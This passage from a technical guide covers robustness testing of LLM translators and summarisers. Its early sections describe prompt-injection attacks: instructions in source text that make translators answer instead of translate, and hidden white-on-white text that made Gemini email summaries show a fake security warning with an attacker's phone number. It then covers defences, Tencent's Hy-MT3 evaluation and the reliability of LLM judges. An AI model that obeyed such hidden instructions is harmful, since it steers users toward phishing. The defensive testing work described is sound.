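The judge's labels also need checking. Under the direct instruction, 95% of the outputs of translation-tuned models ended with a question mark, yet the judge labelled 26% as answers, so at least 21% of the outputs ended with a question mark and were labelled as answers. Answers seldom end with a question mark, so many of those labels were probably wrong. For the general-purpose models and the online services, the overlap is at least 8%.

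The general-purpose models switched tasks most often on both measures. The measures differ on whether the online services did better than the tuned models, since 94% and 95% of the outputs from those two groups ended with a question mark. A team should have people read a sample of outputs from each group before reporting such a difference.

The four online services were tested anonymously, more than a year before Google Translate moved to Gemini. Even if Google Translate was one of them, the result applies to a translator that Google has since replaced for many users. The metamorphic tests described earlier also used Google Translate's older models. A service's robustness to injections does not carry over to its next model, so a developer has to rerun these tests whenever the model changes.

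### Summaries that obey text the reader can't see

Prompt injection is more dangerous in a summariser, because people use summaries to avoid reading the original. In July 2025, the security group 0din described an attack on Google Gemini's email summaries (IT Brew, 2025). The attacker writes an instruction in zero-size white text on a white background and marks it as coming from an administrator. The recipient sees an ordinary email and asks for a summary. Gemini also reads the hidden text, and its summary includes a false security warning with the attacker's phone number.

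Google said it had seen no sign of anyone using the trick in real attacks, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

Forcepoint, a security company, measured this for one email. Its researchers set the criteria for success, then ran a clean version and a version with hidden text through a summariser ten times each.

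| Content of the summary | Clean email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| False amount of 46,200 euros | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time in September | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Name of the real contact | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real deadline in August | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The clean version makes this a much stronger test than a single screenshot, because it rules out that the summariser invents such amounts anyway. Ten successes still leave some doubt about the exact rate, since an attack that works 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten runs.

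The test also covered only one email and one system. ReversingLabs calls the summariser unguarded and the test a laboratory proof of concept, but it also reports a Forcepoint researcher's claim that the attack works reliably in production. The test doesn't support that claim, because a commercial product would normally have some defences.

Attackers have started to try the method. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports a campaign that the security company Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. The emails contained a conventional lure for the recipient and hidden instructions that could make an AI assistant's summary present the email as genuine or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or how many summarisers followed the instructions.

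Hidden text is easier to deal with than a visible instruction, because a summariser has no good reason to use it. The product can render the email and pass only the visible text to the summariser. It should also remove HTML comments and clean up invisible characters. The test for cleaning programs in the previous section also works for hidden text.

A summary must still include instructions that are visible in the original text. If an email says "Pay the attached invoice by Friday", a good summary reports that the sender is asking for payment, rather than presenting the payment as the assistant's own advice, which readers may trust more. Underhill (2026), in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, quotes a researcher who manipulated summaries by Microsoft's Copilot and found the false text much more convincing once it appeared in the assistant's window.

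### Training, separation and detection

The three approaches in this table try to stop a task switch before the output appears.

| Repair | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the model for translation | 26% judged answers under the direct instruction, compared with 46% for general-purpose models | The tuned models still switched tasks |
| Marking off the text and repeating the instruction | In a test on another task, the two strongest prompts stopped all 500 attacks | A weaker prompt let more attacks through than the most basic one |
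| Detecting injections and refusing the text | Some detectors recognise nearly every injection | Refuses harmless texts that the model would have translated |

The WMT comparison is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of tuning, because the two groups consist of different models and the general-purpose models also received four example translations in the prompt. Ordinary translation data may contain few sentences that look like instructions to a translator. Developers could add such sentences, paired with faithful translations, as a form of adversarial training.

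They would then have to test the model on attack formats left out of the training. Google does something similar to defend its office products. It says it generates variants of new attacks, retrains its detection models on some of them and evaluates the models on others.

Developers can separate the source text from their instructions by putting markers around it, telling the model that everything between them is material to translate, and repeating the task after the text. Qin and colleagues tried six prompts of increasing strength with Qwen3-8B, an open model, on the task of labelling a text as positive or negative. With the most basic prompt, 178 of 500 attacks worked. The second prompt did worse, with 265, and the two strongest stopped every attack.

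A stricter prompt can evidently help, but nothing signals when it fails, so only a test can show whether it works. These results may also be too optimistic for translation, where an acceptable output can be any text rather than one of two labels. Markers are tokens in the same sequence as the user's text, so an attacker can imitate them, as the JSON attacks do. The program that fills the template should therefore encode the user's text so that it cannot close its own field.

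**Detection.** Conventional detectors reject a text if they find an injection. The detectors that Qin and colleagues compared rejected 86% to 100% of the attacked texts that Qwen3-8B would have handled correctly. A translation system with such a detector would reject many exam papers and manuals, because they contain instructions.

Their own method, BASIS, tries to predict whether the model will obey. It uses the model's attention weights. For each part of the model that computes attention, it calculates

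ratio = attention to the instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the text)

If 0.3 of the attention goes to the developer's instruction, 0.5 to the user's text and the rest to the structural tokens, the ratio is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 0.375. One small classifier uses these ratios to estimate whether the text contains an injection, and another uses them to estimate whether the model will follow it. The system refuses the text only if both estimates are high.

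This lowered unnecessary refusals on the labelling task to at most 12.4%, and attacks that succeeded and got past the check made up at most 3.8% of the total. But the method needs white-box access, so a company that rents its model from someone else can't use it.

Large products combine several defences. Google says those built into Gemini include classifiers for injected content, reminders to the model about its task, the removal of suspicious links, and requests for the user's confirmation. After the email demonstration, TechRepublic's *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries* noted a report that some of these were not yet fully in place. Google has not said which, if any, protect Google Translate.

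### Checking that a question stays a question

An output check catches task switches that the other defences miss. It tests whether a question in the source is still a question in the translation, and whether an instruction is still an instruction. Two invented French sentences show what a tester would look for.

| Source | Correct translation | Task switch |
|---|---|---|
| "À quelle heure ferme la bibliothèque ?" | "What time does the library close?" | "The library closes at 6 p.m." |
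| "Citez trois fleuves d'Europe." | "Name three European rivers." | "The Danube, the Rhine and the Loire." |

A program that compares punctuation would catch the first error but not the second, which has no question mark on either side. Counting question marks would also miss the error in the Google Translate example, because the faulty output contains the translated question. Checking only whether the output ends with a question mark wouldn't help either, because the correct output ends with the repeated English line. The program has to match each source sentence with its translation and make exceptions for languages that use other punctuation for questions.

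Quality estimation or an LLM judge can compare the sentences by meaning. Besides its list of ordinary errors, the judge in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) has a separate flag for outputs that are not translations at all, so a fluent answer doesn't count as merely a poor translation. But the judge is a language model that reads the same source text, so an injection might mislead it too, and the WMT results suggest it will make mistakes even without one. The test set should include injections aimed at the judge.

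When the check finds a task switch, the service can send the sentence to a dedicated translation model, just as a user can return to Classic mode. That model may translate idioms less well, and idioms were Google's reason for adopting Gemini. Retrying with the same model is riskier. If an attack works half the time, half of the retries will also fail, and the service has to check the second output as well.

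The same uncertainty affects testing. Ten attempts would almost always reveal such a fault, but they would have a 60% chance of missing one that occurs in 5% of attempts. Testers should therefore repeat each input. They should also record the date, device, mode and language settings, because without them nobody can tell whether the people who failed to reproduce the Google Translate answers were using the same translator.

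## Running a test campaign and checking a repair: Tencent's translation models

*Hy-MT3*, Tencent's November 2026 paper on its translation models, covers finding faults, repairing them and checking that the repairs worked. It reports that the older model omitted or added content in 21.2% of 5,000 real-world texts, and the new model did so in 5.5%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Tencent built the models, the test collection and the judge. On another collection, Tencent's judge measured a gain almost eight times as large as a second judge did.

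### What Tencent measured and changed

The older model, Hy-MT2, had already had training against omissions. *Hy-MT2* (2026) describes a stage of reinforcement learning in which a translation with severe repetition or mixed languages earns nothing. An LLM judge scores the others, starting from 100 and deducting 10 to 20 points for each major error and 2 to 5 for each minor one. The reward also depends on length:

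reward = score / 100 − 0.5 × |reference length − output length| / reference length

The length penalty can't exceed 0.5, and the reward can't fall below 0. If the reference has 200 characters and the translation leaves out a ten-character date, the length penalty is only 0.025, whereas a major error lowers the reward by 0.1 to 0.2. So the reward does little to discourage the omission unless the judge flags it.

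Tencent then had its judge TransRubric list the errors that Hy-MT2 and the new Hy-MT3 made when translating the same 5,000 texts, 500 from each of ten fields, including law, medicine and sport. Both models have 30 billion parameters and use about 3 billion of them for each token.

| Result on 5,000 texts | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 83.6 | 91.3 |
| Score below 60 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
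| At least one mistranslation | 56.0% | 31.8% |
| At least one omission or addition | 21.2% | 5.5% |
| At least one terminology error | 28.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one instruction not followed | 16.5% | 9.8% |

Tencent reports these changes as relative reductions of 43% for mistranslations and 74% for omissions and additions. Almost a third of the new model's translations still contain a mistranslation.

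In one example, Hy-MT2 translated the name Xia Yuyu as "summer rains". In another, it left out that an ice hockey match was an exhibition game. Hy-MT3 got both right. It also followed instructions better, mainly because it stopped continuing the source text on its own and kept more of the formatting.

The paper lists new data for computer games, 64 more languages, and work on context and error correction for scanned text, but it gives no training recipe, so other developers can't tell which change reduced the omissions. Tencent also used the same 5,000 texts to diagnose the old model and to measure the new one. Testing on a second set that nobody had analysed would show whether the gains carry over to new texts.

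Hy-MT3 scored higher than Hy-MT2 on 58.9% of the texts and lower on 15.5% (775 texts). The paper doesn't describe what went wrong in those 775, although a developer would look there for new faults caused by the repair.

The paper's title calls the models more robust, but the paper reports no tests with controlled perturbations such as typing errors. It bases one claim of robustness on a 3.2-point lead over a competitor in the miscellaneous category of the 5,000 texts. The test on scanned text comes closest to a robustness test.

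### Errors from scanned text

Tencent tested Hy-MT3 on text that a program had read from images, leaving the program's errors in. The images came from VISTA-Bench, a collection of 2,228 that Tencent's own researchers built. An LLM judge checks each translation against requirements written for that image, which are weighted 3 if core, 2 if supporting and 1 if minor (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *VISTA-Bench*).

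Suppose a shop sign has two requirements, the closing time (core) and polite wording (minor). A polite translation with the wrong time scores

100 × (3 × 0 + 1 × 1) / (3 + 1) = 25

A general quality score might be much higher, because most of the words would be right.

Hy-MT3 scored 45.7 on machine-read text, barely above the 45.5 scored by Gemma 4, Google's general-purpose model of similar size. GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before it answers, scored 52.0. Tencent didn't report a score for Hy-MT2 in this test, so we can't tell whether Hy-MT3 improved on it here. Lv and colleagues did test Hy-MT2 on the same benchmark, but with text that people had corrected and arranged.

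| Model | Machine-read text | Text checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2 | Not reported | 72.8 |
| Hy-MT3 | 45.7 | Not reported |

The gap of 27 points is approximate because the two tests average their results differently, but it suggests that reading the image better would help more than improving the translator further. The two missing scores would show how much of the damage Hy-MT3 repairs. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which Lv and colleagues used to read the images, made errors that people had to correct in 42.7% of the images on average across ten languages.

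A translation model can correct some scanning errors from context but not others. "N0 parking" can only mean "No parking", but a price of £80 misread as £30 looks normal. Testers should count the two kinds separately, because more training can help only with errors that can be corrected from context. For the others, the product can show the user the relevant part of the image or ask a person to check numbers that the scanning software marked as uncertain.

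### A second judge finds smaller gains

Tencent also scored several collections with GEMBA, an older method of prompting an LLM for a quality score. It used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the LLM. This table gives the improvement from Hy-MT2 to Hy-MT3 in points, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| 64 newly supported languages, with Chinese | 27.6 | 20.2 |
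| 64 newly supported languages, with English | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| WMT26 texts | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| Difficult Chinese and English texts | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| FLORES-200, older languages except Chinese and English | 3.8 | 0.6 |

Scores from both judges showed large gains for the new languages. For languages that Hy-MT2 already covered well, GEMBA scores changed very little. GEMBA may be less sensitive to differences between good translations, so this doesn't prove that TransRubric overstates the gains. But Tencent published no GEMBA scores for the 5,000 real-world texts, so its main error rates depend on TransRubric alone. People rated the game translations, but that test didn't include Hy-MT2.

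TransRubric averages the scores given by two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. On general translation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its reasoning mode came first by two points on TransRubric but fourth on GEMBA. One possible explanation is that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores its own translations too highly.

### How well do metrics and judges agree with people?

The WMT26 evaluation task compared automatic scores with human ones. Its annotators marked the errors in three translations of the same text side by side, then scored each translation from 0 to 100. The table shows selected results from Tencent's report, which adds TransRubric's results to the official ones. The column for individual texts shows whether the differences between an evaluator's scores for translations of the same text match the differences between human scores. The column for whole systems shows whether the evaluator ranks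 translation systems as people do.

| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Individual texts | Whole systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric with Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.744 | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| gemba-poly with Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

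The best LLM judges clearly outperformed the older metrics, but the judge based on Llama scored below chrF in Tencent's own table. This contradicts Tencent's statement that all LLM-based evaluators clearly outperformed conventional metrics. A year earlier, Lavie and colleagues had found that metrics that use reference translations still beat LLMs on individual texts.

Adding TransRubric to the same Gemini model improved the result by only 0.002, so the choice of model probably mattered more than the rubric. The result is also weak evidence about the Hy-MT3 scores, for which TransRubric used DeepSeek and Qwen instead of Gemini.

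Tencent compared the DeepSeek and Qwen version of TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 651 translations, three for each of 217 source texts. Each annotator scored every translation once, and TransRubric scored every translation ten times. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, averaged 15.57 points for the ten annotators' scores and 3.31 for the ten TransRubric runs.

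This comparison favours the judge because ten people differ in how strict they are, whereas all ten runs used the same two models. One person scoring a translation ten times would probably also be more consistent than ten different people.

More importantly, TransRubric picked the better translation in 59.91% of the 651 pairs, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator. Three annotators beat it, the best with 61.29%. The correct ranking of each pair came from averaging the annotators' scores after translation experts had revised them, which may have helped the annotators. TransRubric was still wrong on about 260 pairs, so its choice on a single pair is weak evidence.

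### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Repeating a judgement reduces random error but not bias. A judge that overlooks every missing "not" may give the same dangerous translation 97 points ten times in a row.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show how a small human sample can correct this bias. In the simplest version of their method, the estimated difference between two systems is

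automatic difference on unchecked texts + (human difference − automatic difference) on checked texts

Suppose an LLM judge scores the new system 8 points higher on 4,800 texts. On another 200, chosen at random, the judge also gives it a lead of 8 points, but human raters give it a lead of 5. The estimate is 8 + (5 − 8) = 5 points. The full method weights the automatic scores by how closely they correlate with the human ones. If the automatic and human score differences have a correlation of 0.6, the team needs about 0.6², or 36%, fewer human ratings for the same precision.

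Judges also miss serious errors. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had expert linguists mark errors in English–Russian translations. With five existing or adapted prompts, GPT-5.4 found 45% to 50% of the severe errors. A system that merged the findings of three models found 82%. Another expert found 65%, and the annotations from the WMT competition included 27%. So when a judge and a person disagree, either one may have missed an error.

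Other work from 2026 suggests several precautions:

- **Let a program add up the score.** In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a judge's total disagreed with its own list of errors for 96.4% of the translations. Adding examples to the prompt lowered this only to 79.3%.
- **Measure with a different judge from the one used inside the system.** The same study's internal judge scored the translations 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than a separate judge did. It may have been biased or just more lenient.
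- **Check each language.** *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* reports correlations with human ratings above 0.86 for French and Indonesian, but as low as 0.73 among Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. A larger model did no better overall.
- **Plant known errors.** Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, damaged 1,000 texts in Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, with omissions, additions and pieces of the source text. They then tested whether judges could tell these from 1,000 undamaged texts. Random damage is easier to detect than a plausible mistranslation, so a good result is only a minimum requirement.

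Judges vary in how much they favour models from their own family. *FiRE* (2026) found that two older judges, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, strongly favoured their own families. In *M-GATE* (2026), three newer judges favoured models from the same maker by only 0.025 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement among these judges (0.82) was higher than agreement among professional annotators (0.69), but the judges' correlation with the annotators was 0.78.

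A judge of summaries also has to find what is missing, so the earlier test with moved facts gives the judge a list of facts to look for.

A biased judge can also damage the model that it helps to train. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the AI company Cohere. The average score of the team's translator rose over the first three training stages, from 71.3 to 76.2 and then 80.1. In the fourth stage, the team used an LLM judge's scores as the reward, and the average was almost unchanged at 80.0. Some qualities improved, but a few languages with little training text got worse, which the team attributes to the judge's weakness in those languages. A short final stage aimed at the problem cases raised the average to 81.8.

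### How many tests are enough?

The calculation used earlier for rare hallucinations also shows how many random tests a team needs. If a fault affects 2% of inputs, the number for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

which rounds up to 149. For a fault in 0.1% of inputs, the number is 2,995. The inputs have to be independent, so 149 misspelt versions of one sentence don't count as 149 tests. A clean result doesn't show that the fault is absent, only that its rate is probably below 2%.

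An observed error rate also needs a confidence interval. For the omissions and additions that Tencent found in 5.5% of Hy-MT3's 5,000 translations, the formula used earlier for moved facts gives a margin of

1.96 × √(0.055 × 0.945 / 5,000) ≈ 0.006

so the 95% interval runs from 4.9% to 6.1%. It allows for the choice of texts but not for mistakes by the judge, which could be much larger.

This formula fails with few errors. For 2 errors in 100 tests, its lower limit is −0.7%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

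(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), where p is the observed rate, n is the number of tests and z = 1.96

It gives 0.6% to 7.0%. A team that saw two errors in 100 tests therefore can't rule out a rate of one in 15.

### A plan for one translator and one summariser

Suppose an insurance company receives claims in French, often as photographed letters. One system translates them into English, and another summarises each claim file for the employee who handles it. The company could set up its tests as follows.

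| Step | Translator | Summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Collect real inputs | 400 claims, typed and photographed | 400 files, from one page to the longest in use |
| Run them unaltered | Translate each claim several times | Summarise each file several times |
| Choose perturbations | Typing errors, scanning errors, invisible characters, an added instruction | Key fact moved, name swapped, hidden text added, unrelated letters joined |
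| Decide what counts as wrong | Program for dates, amounts and output language; judge for meaning | List of required facts; check that the file supports each statement |
| Review by hand | All flagged outputs and a random sample of the others | The same |
| Group failures by cause | Scanner, sentence splitter, cleaning step or model | Text cut off, fact not selected, fact lost in merging, statement wrong |
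| Rerun after the repair | New claims, another scanning program, unaltered text | New files, names and positions, unaltered text |

The first sample should be random, so that its error rates describe ordinary use. If the system is good, the sample will contain few failures. Kocmi and colleagues found that their model, after only its first training stage, translated over 90% of the training documents without a major error, so they selected the difficult ones for further training. The insurer could likewise keep a second set of difficult claims to help it find the causes of failures, but this set shouldn't count towards the error rate.

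The unaltered runs show which errors, and how much variation, occur without any perturbation.

**Correcting for false alarms.** Suppose the judge flags 80 of 1,000 summaries. People read all 80 and confirm 56. They also read a random 200 of the 920 that passed and find 4 with errors, or 2%. The estimated number of faulty summaries is

56 + 0.02 × 920 ≈ 74

or 7.4%. Counting only confirmed alarms would give 5.6%, and trusting the judge would give 8%. The estimate is rough, because 4 errors in 200 has a Wilson interval from 0.8% to 5.0%. The true total could therefore be anywhere from about 63 to 102. Reading more of the summaries that passed would narrow this range.

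*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) uses a similar safeguard. It has models label 3,000 translations and checks their labels against 500 translations that the author labelled by hand.

Suppose the translator mistranslates 48 of 400 claims that contain scanning errors. The insurer groups the failures and finds that many come from misread words, so it adds a program that corrects the text before translation. People then check the new translations of the same 400 claims to compare the two versions.

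| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 342 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 33 | 15 |

Only the 43 claims on which the versions differ show whether the repair helped. If it had made no difference, about half of them would have improved. The test statistic is

(33 − 10) / √(33 + 10) ≈ 3.5

A value above 1.96 would occur by chance in less than 5% of tests, counting differences in either direction. The error rate fell from 12% to 6.25%, a drop of 5.75 percentage points, with a margin of

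1.96 × √(33 + 10 − (33 − 10)² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. If the team had used 400 different claims for each version, the margin would have been about 4.0 points. Gao and colleagues also found that comparing systems on the same texts was generally more efficient for WMT data.

For Tencent's 5,000 texts, the same calculation with 2,945 improvements and 775 losses gives about 36. Chance therefore can't explain the result, but bias in the judge could explain part of it.

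The ten new failures need as much attention as the 33 successes. If seven of them occurred because the correction program changed rare surnames, the insurer can exempt names from correction and run the test again. The new test should use fresh claims, because a repair adjusted to these 400 may work less well on others. The unaltered claims show whether the correction program harms text that was already right.

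**Allowing for many comparisons.** If nothing has changed, a team that tests 20 perturbations, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 64% chance of at least one, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which lowers the risk for each test to 0.25% and raises the required value from 1.96 to 3.02. The repair for scanning errors would still pass. Teams should choose their main comparisons before they see the results. Otherwise they can keep dividing the data until something looks significant.

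### TextAttack, CheckList and other software

TextAttack, the library by Morris and colleagues described at the beginning, can generate many of the perturbations. Besides its invisible-character attack, it includes versions of Seq2Sick and Morpheus for systems that generate text. Its built-in translation goals are based on wording, such as lowering BLEU, so a team that wants to count wrong facts has to add its own oracle. Searches also get expensive when every attempt is a paid LLM query.

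CheckList, another open-source library from 2020, suits planned tests better than searches. It has three types of test. The first uses simple inputs with known requirements, such as "The claim is for £80" for a translator. The second checks that the output stays the same after a harmless change, such as misspelling a word in that sentence. The third checks that the output changes as expected, for example when "£80" becomes "£90". As with TextAttack, someone has to write the function that decides whether two translations agree.

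Both libraries predate most LLM translators. CheckList has had little development since 2021, and TextAttack's releases have become rare. Both are still useful sources of perturbations and test designs, but teams should try them with their current software before building a campaign on them. LLMORPH, described earlier, is a newer starting point for metamorphic tests. TransRubric is also open-source, so teams can check it against their own human ratings.

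### Keeping failures as regression tests

Each confirmed failure should become a regression test, which the team reruns after every change to the model, prompt, scanner or cleaning step. The team should record the original input, the perturbation, the faulty output, and the versions and settings of every component. The record should also state what a correct output must contain, rather than one correct wording. For a claim about a stolen camera, the requirement might be "the amount is £80 and the theft happened on 3 May".

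Because an LLM's output varies, tests for serious faults need to be repeated here too. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, 29 runs have a 95% chance of catching it.

Compressing a model to save memory is also a reason to rerun the tests. On Tencent's instruction-following test, 8-bit compression barely changed the largest Hy-MT3 model's score, but one 8-bit format lowered the smallest model's score from 68.3 to 65.1. A compressed version running on a phone may therefore behave differently from the version the developer tested.

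The team should keep part of the collection out of training so that the model can't pass by memorising the answers. The team also needs to test a fresh random sample from time to time, because old failures can't reveal new kinds of fault or show how often users encounter faults.
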